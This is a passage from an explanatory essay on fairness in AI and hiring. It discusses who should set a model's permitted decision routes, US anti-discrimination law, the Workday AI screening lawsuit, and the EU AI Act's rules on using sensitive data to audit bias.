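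Some of this disagreement disappears once questions of fact are set aside, because supporters of equal treatment can accept that a model should describe draft law correctly. People still disagree about scarce goods such as jobs and loans, and about how much responsibility an employer has for disadvantages that arose before anyone applied.

Another view is that neither researchers nor developers should decide. Legislatures could do it instead. Voters can replace them, and a statute binds every company equally, whereas a developer can change a model's behavior overnight without telling anyone. But legislatures won't make rules for things like advice before a blind date. The people affected could also decide, since they often know which routes carry prejudice. But they may disagree with one another, and they include the applicants who lose from a correction. Okanović and colleagues write that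 choosing the permitted routes takes domain expertise and consideration of affected groups, which leaves open who makes the final decision.

In practice, the developer decides whenever nobody else does, as the Meta researchers did when they labeled their prompts. A sensible division would leave jobs, loans and housing to the law, and let users choose whether to get advice tailored to their race or sex. Developers would still have to set defaults for everything else, and publishing those defaults would at least let people object.

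### What the law requires

The main American law on employment discrimination is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. It prohibits disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. It also covers disparate impact, where a practice has discriminatory effects, but an employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Okanović and colleagues borrow the term "business necessity" for permitted routes. In the engineering example, the direct penalty is disparate treatment, and the deduction for career breaks could lead to a disparate-impact claim.

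The law also limits the remedies. In 1991 Congress barred employers from adjusting employment test scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Giving points back to women, as in the path-specific calculation, would probably be illegal if the score counts as such a test. Methods that reach demographic parity by shifting each group's predictions carry the same risk. Ignoring career breaks for everyone would not raise that problem.

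Recent federal changes have mostly moved toward equal treatment. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the order that required federal contractors to practice affirmative action, and in April 2025 he told agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. The lending rule of April 2026 went further by dropping disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. But an executive order can't repeal Title VII, so workers can still bring disparate-impact claims in court.

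The lawsuit against the software company Workday is the leading test of how these laws apply to AI. Derek Mobley filed it in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

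Accounts differ on which claims the federal judge allowed to proceed in June 2026. Gao and colleagues list race, sex and age, while *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software* (Sunil, 2026) describes disability discrimination and violations of California employment law. Workday argued that California's civil rights laws don't apply. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, the judge called that position "odd" because it would seem to expose the company to the laws of every other state and country. The June ruling doesn't establish that the software discriminated, but the case already matters to developers because Workday supplies the software and other companies do the hiring.

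Some laws require companies to look for bias before anyone sues. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, and the EU's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high-risk, as Gao and colleagues note. An auditor needs to know who belongs to each group to compare them, but European privacy law restricts the use of data on race, religion, health and sexual orientation.

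Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, makes a narrow exception for specially protected data, such as race. The provider of a high-risk system may process these data if doing so is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not suffice. The provider must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception to other AI systems and postponing the rules for high-risk ones, so companies planning to rely on it should check the current text. Sex and age are not specially protected categories, so bias by sex or age is easier to audit than bias by race.
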